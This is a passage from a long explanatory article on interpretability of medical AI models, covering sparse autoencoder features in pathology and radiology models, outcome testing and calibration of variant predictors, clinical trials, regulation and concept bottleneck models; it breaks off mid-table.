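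Some annotation probes also detect something simpler than the feature they are named after. A MAPS probe trained to recognise a protein's active site, where its chemical reaction takes place, reached an AUROC of 0.945, but a baseline given only the identity of the amino acid reached 0.919. The probe was mostly detecting the kinds of amino acid that tend to occur in active sites. Any mutation that replaces one of these would lower the probe's output, even outside an active site, and the language model could then describe damage to an active site that does not exist. Other probes performed well against such baselines, including those for how deeply a position lies inside the folded protein.

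Goodfire says that the explanations are hypotheses for experts to review, and that annotation probes can only detect mechanisms that people already know about. It suggests using SAEs to find others. Researchers could test whether the explanations are faithful with the existing tools. They could remove the part of the embeddings that the splice-site probe uses, rerun the pathogenicity probe, and see whether the score falls for the mutations that EVEE attributes to splicing. If a mutation's score did not fall, splicing was not the reason for it.

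## The case for studying model internals in medical imaging

Studying a model's internals has an advantage in medical imaging that it lacks in genomics, because a doctor can look at what a feature responds to. A pathologist can examine the tissue images on which a feature is most active and recognise what they share, such as red blood cells or a fold in the tissue. The pathologist can then name the feature even if no database has a label for it, whereas Brixi and colleagues had to start from known concepts in genomics.

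*Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that studying a model's internals could help separate biology from "batch effects", differences in how laboratories prepare and scan slides. The team works at PathAI, a pathology company, and studied the company's own model, PLUTO. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the University of Washington and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, adds an argument about tasks beyond routine human skill, such as inferring a tumour's mutations from an ordinary slide. Pathologists can't readily check such a prediction by eye, but they could look at the features behind it and judge whether these are tissue structures or defects in the slide.

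### From an image to a named feature

An SAE works on an image embedding just as it does on a DNA embedding. The main difference is how much of the input each embedding covers. The radiology studies below use one embedding for a whole X-ray or a whole slice of a scan, so a feature can indicate that a slice contains a kidney but not where the kidney is.

Pathology encoders work on small patches of a slide. In Kim and colleagues' study, each patch is 128 micrometres wide, roughly ten cells across. The encoder, Virchow2, represents a patch by 1,280 numbers, and the SAE rewrites these as a combination of at most 30 features from a dictionary of 40,960. Plotting a feature's activity patch by patch shows where on the slide it occurs.

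After training the SAE, researchers run it over a large collection of images and pick out the ones that activate each feature most strongly. They then need a description of what those images have in common. People wrote these descriptions in the pathology studies, while the radiology studies used MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), rather than a radiologist.

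### What ten features can recover from a scan

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) ran the largest radiology study, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They trained SAEs on the embeddings of 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, a biomedical model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. For each model, they tried 32 versions of the SAE with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features. They held out the scans from three of the ten institutions as a test set.

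Their headline results are an R² of up to 0.941 and recovery of up to 87.8% of the model's performance from 10 features. R² is the share of variation in the embeddings that the SAE's reconstruction accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect reconstruction. Both figures are the best results for the model whose embeddings were reconstructed more accurately.

| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| R² across the 32 SAEs | 0.890 to 0.941 | 0.649 to 0.841 |
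| AUROC with the full embedding | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| Share of that AUROC with the best SAE | 90.2% | 93.0% |
| Share of that AUROC with 10 features | 87.8% | 82.4% |
| AUROC that this share implies | about 0.80 | about 0.75 |

The percentages overstate how much performance the ten features keep, because they are shares of an AUROC, and guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Guessing would therefore "recover" 55% of BiomedParse's performance. The ten features keep about 73% of the full embedding's gain over guessing for BiomedParse, and about 61% for DINOv3.

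A high R² is also weak evidence that features mean anything, because an SAE can reconstruct the embeddings of an untrained model well. As a control, Wesp and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. R² reached 0.915, higher than any SAE achieved on DINOv3, yet AUROC stayed between 0.606 and 0.651.

The result is also limited because the tasks concern anatomy, such as which organs appear in a slice, and the dataset leaves out scans that show disease. Telling a liver from a lung is much easier than finding a small tumour in the liver, and ten features might lose the detail that a diagnosis needs.

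### Chest X-rays and written reports

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) used X-ray data that does include disease. They trained an SAE on MedCLIP, a model that had learned from chest X-rays and their reports. To test whether a feature stands for one finding, they correlated its activity with each medical label and used entropy to measure how widely the correlations spread across labels. Lower entropy means that a feature is tied more closely to a single label. The average was 2.25 for SAE features and 2.38 for the raw embedding, a small improvement.

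The difference was clearer in the names. MedGemma named the features from the images that activated them most, and 21 distinct names passed an accuracy test described below, compared with two for the raw embedding. The 21 include "Right-sided pleural effusion with loculations" (fluid around the lung, trapped in pockets). They also include both "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema", so they represent fewer than 21 separate concepts.

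*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used SAE features to help write radiology reports. According to Wesp and colleagues, it showed that a small number of features can represent clinically relevant concepts in a chest X-ray. It relied on paired text to label the concepts, and whole-body CT and MRI collections lack such text. Renzulli and colleagues describe its diagnostic performance as competitive. A report built from named features would be easier to trace than one generated directly from an embedding, but only if the names are correct.

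Wesp and colleagues also used their named features to search for images from a written request. They tested one request, for an abdominal CT slice from an elderly patient. The BiomedParse features returned chest images, while the DINOv3 features found the right part of the body but did not account for the patient's age. Neither this study nor *MedSAE* changed any of its named features to see how a prediction was affected.

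### Cell types in pathology models

Le and colleagues checked the names of their features in a way that doesn't rely on visual judgment. They used a program called PathExplore to count cells of different types, then correlated the counts with the activity of each of their 3,072 features. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For each cell type, they reported the best-matching feature.

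| Cell type | Highest correlation with any one feature |
|---|---|
| Plasma cells | 0.70 |
| Lymphocytes | 0.63 |
| Macrophages | 0.38 |
| Cancer cells | 0.37 |
| Fibroblasts | 0.21 |

The method works best for plasma cells. The feature that tracks them had a correlation below 0.1 with every other cell type, whereas the best single number in the raw embedding reached only 0.29 for plasma cells and also correlated with other cell types. The evidence for fibroblasts is weak because a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in their count. Another weakness is that a model predicted the counts.

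Choosing the best of 3,072 features raises these figures a little by luck. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) scores SAE features against genetic signatures of cell types. It sorts each encoder's features into the same number of groups, so every encoder has roughly the same chance of a lucky match.

Le and colleagues ran the same analysis on a model trained on everyday photographs, found little correlation with cell counts, and concluded that training on pathology images matters. In Wesp and colleagues' radiology study, however, the general-purpose model had the more coherent features. The two results are compatible if a general model learns to recognise something as large as an organ but its training doesn't require it to tell a plasma cell from a lymphocyte.

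Many of PLUTO's features also depend on how the laboratory stained the tissue. Only 247 features had both kinds of stain among the 100 patches that activated them most, while the study classes 1,825 as specific to one kind. A name that fits a feature on one kind of slide may therefore be of little use on another. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, whose abstract is nearly identical to that of Le and colleagues, adds that SAEs do not yet produce features that each represent a single concept. Le and colleagues list interventions among the method's possible benefits, but they claim contributions only in naming features and measuring what they correlate with.

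### Whether the names are more than plausible guesses

Naming a feature after what its top images have in common can give it the wrong name. A person or a language model can find something in common between almost any twenty medical images, and the images that activate a feature most strongly are a biased sample of what it responds to. In a hypothetical example, a feature is active on 1,000 chest X-rays. The top 20 all show fluid around the lung, so it is named "fluid around the lung". But the feature responds to the drainage tube that doctors insert to remove the fluid, so 600 of the 1,000 X-rays show no fluid.

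Renzulli and colleagues used a test that could catch this mistake. They gave MedGemma a feature's proposed name and a set of images, half of which activated the feature, and asked which images matched the name. In the invented example, suppose that 40 of 100 active images show fluid, and 10 of 100 inactive ones do. Sorting by the name would classify 40 active and 90 inactive images correctly, an accuracy of 65%. This is below the 70% that the 21 names in *MedSAE* had to reach. The best name reached 82%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy dropped when the researchers shuffled the names among features, so the names carry some information, though a name with 70% accuracy is still wrong for three images in ten.

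Wesp and colleagues used an easier test. MedGemma described each feature from five of its most active images and their metadata, which included the part of the body. A second run of MedGemma then saw the same five images and had to pick the right description from five. It chose correctly for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 of 100 expected from guessing. But the wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen other features, so many probably named a different organ or type of scan. The second run also saw only the images used to write the description, so the test could not show whether the feature is also active on images that don't fit it. The 100 features were also the ones that scored highest for coherence, out of a dictionary of 8,192.

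MedGemma both wrote the names and judged them in these two studies, so its judgments may repeat its naming mistakes. If it regularly mistook a skin fold for a collapsed lung, it would write the wrong name and then confirm it. Wesp and colleagues call evaluation by human experts a key next step, and Renzulli and colleagues consider it necessary for judging clinical relevance and safety.

Kim and colleagues had two board-certified pathologists look at the most active patches for a feature and describe the dominant pattern. For subtler features, the pathologists also looked at artificial images from Emb2Img, a program that turns embeddings back into pictures of tissue. The researchers raised one feature step by step while holding the others fixed, and the pathologists watched the picture change. When the "lymphocyte" feature rose, more lymphocytes appeared.

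This is better than a language model's guess, but it is not a blinded test, because the pathologists refined each feature's name while looking at images that the researchers had selected or generated for it. A blinded test would give other pathologists the name and new patches, and ask them to sort the patches without knowing which ones activate the feature. This would be the *MedSAE* test with pathologists in place of MedGemma, and it could also measure how often two pathologists agree.

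Measurements of gene activity provide a check that doesn't rely on visual judgement. Kim and colleagues used lymph node tissue from four patients with breast cancer, in which other researchers had measured gene activity at 18,582 spots. A feature that the pathologists had linked to tumour cells was most active where the gene *PIGR* was active, with a correlation of 0.49. *PIGR* is typical of epithelial cells, the kind from which breast cancer arises and which a healthy lymph node does not normally contain. This gives the pathologists' label some biological support, though evidence from four patients is limited.

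### Changing a feature in a pathology model

A correct name should also predict what happens when someone changes the feature. Kim and colleagues tested this on a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. They scored every feature for its effect on the prediction, then switched off the highest-scoring ones. Switching off five was enough to change the prediction from "tumour" to "normal" in over 80% of 1,000 patches. For comparison, they also switched off features in random order. This comparison is demanding only if the random features come from the 30 or so that are active on the patch, since switching off an inactive feature changes nothing.

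In another experiment, the researchers trained a tumour classifier on data in which tissue folds appeared with normal samples, so it learned the shortcut of treating a fold as a sign of health. When they tested it on data with folds in the tumour samples, its sensitivity, the share of tumours it caught, fell from 0.990 to 0.612. Switching off five features that respond to folds raised it to 0.950 without retraining.

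This is the strongest practical result for SAEs in pathology so far, because it corrects an error that would cause missed cancers. But the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew which features to look for. A real shortcut may be harder to find and may not match a few features as closely. *EXPOSE* (2026) applies SAEs to a related problem, making pathology embeddings robust to changes in image source.

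Kim and colleagues also studied a model that predicts mutations in *EGFR*, a gene that matters for choosing lung cancer drugs. Two of the most influential features responded to "hobnailing", where tumour cells bulge into the space inside a gland. They call this a previously unrecognised marker of the mutation. The stronger feature had a correlation of 0.33 with mutation status across 530 patients, which accounts for about 11% of the variation, and the patients came from the same public collection on which the SAE was trained. Kim and colleagues say in the preprint that the marker needs validation in independent cohorts.

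Their most ambitious experiment simulated a therapy that gives patients more of their own immune cells. They raised ten lymphocyte features in the tumours of 76 breast cancer patients, and a survival model then predicted lower risk. This shows that the model associates lymphocytes with longer survival, but it cannot establish that the therapy works, because the model learned from patients who happened to have more lymphocytes and may have lived longer for other reasons. Kim and colleagues agree that such simulations cannot replace clinical trials.

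These experiments treat a tissue pattern as one feature or a short list of them. *SCALE* (2026) questions this for another pathology model, UNI2-h, because a pattern may depend on how several features are active together. It averages every feature's activity over the patches that best show a pattern, then shifts the embedding towards those averages. If this produces more realistic changes than raising one feature, a single feature's name only partly describes the pattern.

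### A feature that responds to formal wording

The most carefully controlled experiment on a single feature in this field concerns the question asked about an X-ray rather than the X-ray itself. Vision-language models answer questions about images, and some change their answer when a doctor rewords the question. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested nine models on 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings that kept the meaning. The "flip rate", or how often the answer changed between yes and no, ranged from 3% to 37% across the models.

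To find out why, Sadanandan and Behzadan studied 158 flips by MedGemma 4B, a small version of MedGemma, using an SAE that Google had already trained on its general Gemma model. The activity of feature 3818 often changed sharply between the original question and the rewording. The feature was highly active for "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" and nearly inactive for "Does this show a big heart?" The word "evidence" alone did not explain the difference, because a casual question containing it produced low activity. They concluded that the feature responds to formal wording and makes the model less likely to answer yes.

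They then removed the change in this feature from the model's activity and measured the "margin", the model's score for yes minus its score for no. On average, the margin moved 45% of the way back to its value for the original question, but only 23 of the 158 answers flipped back. A partial recovery can leave the answer unchanged. For example, if the margin is +1 for the original question and −2 for the rewording, recovering 45% of the difference brings it to −0.65, which is still a no. The same procedure had almost no effect on 158 questions that the model had answered consistently, so it does not simply disturb the model.

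The feature therefore causes some flips but is not a full explanation. One of the paper's examples contradicts the simple account. MedGemma answered no to a casual question about atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and yes when the same question was worded formally.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried switching the feature off permanently. The flip rate fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, at a cost of 1.3 percentage points in accuracy, while switching off a comparable feature unrelated to flips left it at 15.4%. (The paper gives baselines for this model from 6.7% to 18.2% on the same collection of X-rays, partly because it counts flips in different ways and on different sets of questions.)

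Rewriting each question into a fixed template, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", is much simpler and achieved two thirds of that reduction. It lowered the flip rate to 12.4%, reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points, and requires no access to the model's internals. Combining the two methods lowered the rate to 9.2%, so the SAE did improve on the template alone.

The study's most worrying result also came from a test that needed no SAE. With a blank image in place of the X-ray, the larger MedGemma 27B still gave the same answer to 85% of questions. Its flip rate was 9.4%, half that of the smaller model on the same questions, so by that measure it would have looked like the more dependable of the two.

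## The case for testing outcomes instead of explaining models

The blank-image test of MedGemma revealed a serious fault without access to the model's internals. Some doctors and philosophers think trust in a model should rest on thorough tests like this, and that an explanation is at best an extra.

Proponents of testing outcomes point out that medicine has long used treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone could explain its effect. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments based on convincing explanations, however, have done harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, and it took clinical trials to show that they were wrong. Researchers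 also expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped their trial early because people taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not.

### Reliability as a reason for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explanations cannot provide the trust people want from them. Suppose one network classifies skin cancers and a second program produces a heatmap of what the network relied on. A doctor who trusts the network because of the heatmap needs a reason to believe the heatmap is correct. But the second program may be as hard to inspect as the network, so the doctor has the same problem deciding whether to trust the heatmap.

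Their alternative is "computational reliabilism". A doctor is justified in believing a model's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- the program's results agree with known solutions and with experimental data;
- the results do not depend on arbitrary choices in how its developers built the model;
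- similar programs have a record of success or failure;
- experts in the field have examined and approved it.

Doctors already use MRI scanners on this basis, since few of them could explain in full how a scanner works.

The argument works well against explanations that people take on faith, but less well against those they have tested. Kim and colleagues, for example, switched off the features that seemed to drive a tumour classifier and saw its predictions change. Durán and Jongsma also give explanations a larger role than their main claim suggests. They say that reliabilism does not require transparency, but later propose transparency as a further sign of reliability and call it "necessary, although not sufficient".

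They also accept that a reliable prediction does not settle what a doctor should do. If a model correctly predicts a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby, two doctors who both want to keep the baby safe may act differently. One may give antibiotics at once, and the other may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this convincing but still see reason for fear, because a justified belief is not enough to justify an action.

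Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a more practical objection in 2021, when they called explanations of individual predictions a "false hope". Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), who defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarise the objection fairly: explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but a doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense, and falls back on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor may assume the model responded to the kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same place.

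Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A doctor knows what a blood glucose level means and can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. By the same reasoning, the objection should apply strongly to DNA, where one letter means as little to a reader as one pixel.

Clinicians can assess a model without an explanation of how it works. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) lists seven questions to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool, none of which are about the model's inner workings. They include whether its developers studied similar patients, what they compared it with, and what happens when it is wrong.

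### An experiment with deliberately biased models

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help doctors notice when a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

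Each participant first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the areas the model had used.

| What participants saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
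|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave participants less accurate than they were without AI.

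The heatmaps revealed the bias. One model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another linked heart failure to being overweight, and its heatmaps highlighted body fat, a member of the team told Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). These explanations were therefore partly faithful to the models, but they did not protect people from the error.

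Better preparation might have helped. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of participants did not know that AI could be biased in this way. The type of explanation may also matter. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports a more favourable result for explanations that readers can check against the X-ray, though its task was a simpler yes-or-no judgement about fluid around the lung. The wrong advice also came with the same X-rays for every reader, so the researchers could not fully separate its effect from the difficulty of those images.

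Jabbour and colleagues' result is strong evidence against relying on a busy clinician to catch a model's mistakes from a heatmap, but weaker evidence against developers using explanations before release. A developer who saw heatmaps highlight bones in hundreds of X-rays would have a good chance of noticing the problem. An outcome test could also have found it by measuring how often the model wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in patients over 80. But testers have to think of the right group to check, which is easy for age and much harder for something like a fold in a tissue sample.

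### Turning a score into evidence in genetics

Clinical geneticists already apply outcome testing to prediction software. To decide whether a mutation causes disease, a laboratory combines evidence such as how common the mutation is in the population, what it does in laboratory tests, and what software predicts. US guidelines from 2015 grade this evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* (2024) reports that the guidelines limited software to "supporting" and did not specify which programs or cut-offs to use, so laboratories applied the guidelines inconsistently.

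In 2018 Tavtigian and colleagues proposed giving each grade a number, according to *The PS4-likelihood ratio calculator*. The number is a likelihood ratio, or how many times as common a piece of evidence is among harmful mutations as among harmless ones. If 40% of harmful mutations and 10% of harmless ones get a certain score, that score has a likelihood ratio of 4.

The calculation starts from a prior, the probability that the mutation is harmful before anyone considers the evidence. Laboratories usually set it at 0.10. They convert it to odds by dividing the probability of harm by the probability of no harm, which gives 0.10/0.90 = 0.111. Then they multiply:

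odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability. Very strong evidence has a likelihood ratio of 350. The ratios for strong, moderate and supporting evidence are the square root, fourth root and eighth root of 350. *OtoVCE* (2026), a system for interpreting mutations linked to hearing loss, also uses this rule.

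| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability that the mutation is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.111 | 0.10 |
| Supporting | 2.08 | 0.231 | 0.19 |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 0.481 | 0.32 |
| Strong | 18.7 | 2.08 | 0.68 |

A laboratory needs a probability of at least 0.90 to call a mutation "likely pathogenic", so a strong prediction is not enough by itself. Adding moderate evidence of another kind just reaches that threshold, because 0.111 × 18.7 × 4.33 gives odds of 9.0, which is a probability of 0.90. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the mutation is harmful.

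The remaining task is to work out which scores should receive which grade. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) did this for 13 programs in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, on behalf of ClinGen, a consortium that sets standards for interpreting mutations. They used 11,834 missense mutations with ClinVar labels, leaving out those in the programs' training data where lists of that data were available. For each program, they moved a narrow window along the range of scores and compared how many harmful and harmless mutations fell inside it. They gave a score a grade only if the cautious end of the estimated range for its likelihood ratio was high enough.

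Pejaver and colleagues estimated a lower prior of 0.0441 from rare mutations in a large population database. With a lower prior, reaching the same final probability takes stronger evidence, so their likelihood ratios for supporting, moderate and strong evidence are 2.41, 5.79 and 33.5 instead of 2.08, 4.33 and 18.7. For the program REVEL, a score of at least 0.932 counts as strong evidence of harm, 0.773 to 0.932 as moderate, and 0.644 to 0.773 as supporting. Nearly all the grades held up on 9,114 mutations added to ClinVar later.

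Calibration shows how strongly each score suggests that a mutation is harmful or harmless, which an AUROC cannot do. It also exposed a serious error in common practice. The developers of CADD, a widely used program, recommended treating scores of 20 or more as a sign of harm. But a score of about 20 has a likelihood ratio of only 0.157, which makes it moderate evidence that a mutation is harmless. Pejaver and colleagues found this by comparing scores with labels, without studying how CADD works.

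Researchers have since calibrated newer programs in the same way:

- *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* (2025) calibrated its own new predictor, as well as AlphaMissense and ESM1b, a protein language model.
- *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* (2025) tested AlphaMissense on BRCA1 alone. Scores of 0.75 or more had a likelihood ratio of about 7, which is moderate evidence of harm. Only 5% of the mutations fell in the range where the score says nothing useful.
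- *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (2026) calibrated REVEL, AlphaMissense and MutPred2 separately for individual genes or for groups of similar protein domains.

Separate calibration matters because a grade that is right on average may be wrong for a particular gene. ClinGen's guidelines also express the grades as points: 1 for supporting, 2 for moderate and 4 for strong. A total of 6 points corresponds to a 0.90 probability that the mutation is pathogenic. A mutation might have 4 points from other evidence. If its score counts as supporting under the general calibration, the total is 5 and the mutation remains uncertain. If the same score counts as moderate under the calibration for that gene, the total is 6 and the mutation becomes likely pathogenic.

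These grades affect patients' results. *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations* (Dubé, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the new thresholds to uncertain mutations that laboratories had already reported after clinical testing. EVEE's score would need similar calibration before a laboratory could count it as graded evidence, however high its AUROC.

### popEVE and patients without a diagnosis

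Calibration needs labelled mutations, and a gene that nobody has linked to a disease has none labelled harmful. popEVE, a model from Harvard Medical School and the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona, is designed to give scores that are comparable across all genes, including these. It combines patterns from evolution with data on mutations found in the general population. A mutation that looks damaging gets a less severe score if healthy people often have damaging mutations in the same gene.

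popEVE, published in *Nature Genetics* in November 2025, was tested on about 31,000 families with a child who has a severe developmental disorder, many of whom had no genetic diagnosis. It found suspicious mutations in 442 genes, of which 123 were new candidates for causing such disorders. It could also pick out likely causes from the child's DNA alone, which helps when the parents' DNA is unavailable.

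A candidate gene must be confirmed before it counts as a diagnosis, usually by finding more patients with similar symptoms and mutations in the same gene, or through laboratory work. Harvard Medical School said that other laboratories had since confirmed 25 of the 123 candidates. Supporters of outcome testing want this kind of evidence because it comes from outside the team and does not depend on how popEVE reached its scores. For the other 98, the main evidence is still the developers' own analysis.

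### A randomised trial in breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, is a stronger example from medical imaging. It tested Transpara, a system built for reading mammograms that is not a foundation model. The trial shows what outcome testing can achieve, but it provides little evidence about how foundation models such as Virchow2 or MedGemma would perform.

The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening methods. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Usually, one radiologist read the mammograms with low scores and two read the ones with high scores.

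Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. However, finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in early 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI screening was not worse.

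An accuracy test on stored images could not have shown this, because the result also depends on how radiologists respond to the AI. A less accurate model could serve patients better than a more accurate one if doctors use it more sensibly. MASAI tested radiologists and AI working together, but only in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. It has not shown whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

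### What regulators ask for

US and European rules ask for both evidence and transparency, but neither generally requires developers to explain a network's internal calculations.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device, so developers must provide evidence that it is safe and effective for its stated use. That evidence rarely includes a randomised trial like MASAI. Many products reach the market because they are similar enough to an existing device, with tests on stored images as the main evidence of accuracy.

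Some software that advises doctors is exempt from device regulation, but only if it doesn't analyse images and lets doctors review the basis for its advice themselves. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how developers can meet the second condition. This condition is based on the assumption that a doctor who can see the reasons for a bad recommendation will catch it. That assumption failed in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, but their study concerned heatmaps, and a written list of symptoms and test results may be easier to judge.

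The European Union's AI Act treats much medical AI as high-risk. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, to allow human oversight, and to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The developer must also monitor the system after it goes on sale. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

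The Act's wording is ambiguous. On one reading, a hospital could interpret a risk score properly if it knew how often each score is right, which requires calibration but not an explanation. A stricter reading would require reasons for each prediction.

### Where outcome testing is difficult

Rare diseases do not provide enough cases for testing. If a condition affects one person in 50,000, a trial as large as MASAI would expect to include about two people who have it. Calibration has the same problem. Pejaver and colleagues normally required at least 100 labelled mutations in each window, and many single genes have fewer than that in total. Pooling similar genes or protein domains provides more data, but assumes that a score means the same thing in all of them.

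Test results may not hold under conditions that differ from those of the test. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen. A new scanner or a different group of patients can likewise change how well an imaging model works.

Cinà and colleagues add that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients, and can soon be out of date. They suggest using explanations to reject implausible models before a trial begins. This seems a reasonable way to save time and money, provided that models with plausible explanations still go through the trial. They also argue that hospitals need not choose between testing a model and explaining it. That is fair, but it does not show that explanations add much once testing is thorough.

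In genetics, the test labels may be wrong in a way that favours the software. Since 2015, laboratories have been able to use predictions from programs such as SIFT and PolyPhen-2 as part of the evidence for a label. If a laboratory submits that label to ClinVar, and researchers later use it to test a new program, the new program scores higher for agreeing with the old ones. Removing the new program's training data from the test set does not solve this.

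An invented example shows how much label errors from older programs could matter. Suppose ClinVar labels 100 mutations as harmful and 100 as harmless, and a new program gives a high score to 40 of the first group and 5 of the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8, which is moderate evidence. Now suppose that 10 of the 40 are really harmless, and that laboratories labelled them harmful partly because older programs made the same mistake. The new program has then given high scores to 30 of 90 harmful mutations and 15 of 110 harmless ones, so the true likelihood ratio is 2.4, which is supporting evidence. The real effect is probably much smaller, because software was only part of the evidence for the labels, but researchers cannot measure it from ClinVar labels alone.

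Supporters of outcome testing respond to these problems by proposing that hospitals keep comparing a model's predictions with later diagnoses, and stop using it if its accuracy falls. This works best when outcomes are known quickly. Researchers in the MASAI trial had to wait about two years to count interval cancers, and a mutation that raises the risk of cancer at 60 may take decades to show its effect in a child who carries it. Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations could help, because doctors who see a strange reason for a prediction can report it before the outcome is known.

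New laboratory assays are a quicker way to test a model's predictions about mutations, and they avoid ClinVar's labels. They can cover thousands of mutations in one gene, including some that no doctor has yet seen in a patient. They are an independent check only if developers have not trained the model on the results. An assay also measures a particular function of a protein in cells grown in a laboratory, so a mutation that leaves that function intact may still cause disease in another way.

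## The case for models that are interpretable by construction

Outcome tests and added explanations leave the network unchanged. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for replacing it with a model whose own calculation people can follow, at least where mistakes could cause serious harm. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version of the paper in 2019.

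Rudin's argument is about explanations added after training, which are usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the original on every input, nobody would need the original. The two must therefore differ on some inputs, or in her words, "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation is right for 90% of patients, a doctor cannot tell which 10% it is wrong for.

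A model that closely imitates another model's predictions can still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race. A judge who treated the second model as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the software used race. EVEE has a similar weakness because its scores come from different classifiers than the material for its explanations.

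Durán and Jongsma also distrust added explanations, but they would rely on evidence that the model is reliable instead of changing it. Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations meant to reproduce a whole model. A narrower claim, such as "this classifier relies on tissue folds", can be true without describing everything else the classifier does.

### Concept bottlenecks: from image to findings to diagnosis

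Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays in two steps. One network, g, turns the image x into scores for ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. A second network, f, turns those scores into a severity grade:

predicted grade = f(g(x)).

The second network never receives the image, so all its information comes from the ten scores, which are the "bottleneck". Training the model requires images on which radiologists have already graded each finding.

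A doctor who disagrees with a finding can change its score and recompute the grade. Suppose the grade is a weighted sum of scores that each run from 0 to 3. A doctor who notices that the supposed bone spurs are a flaw in the image could then correct the bone spur score.

| Finding | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
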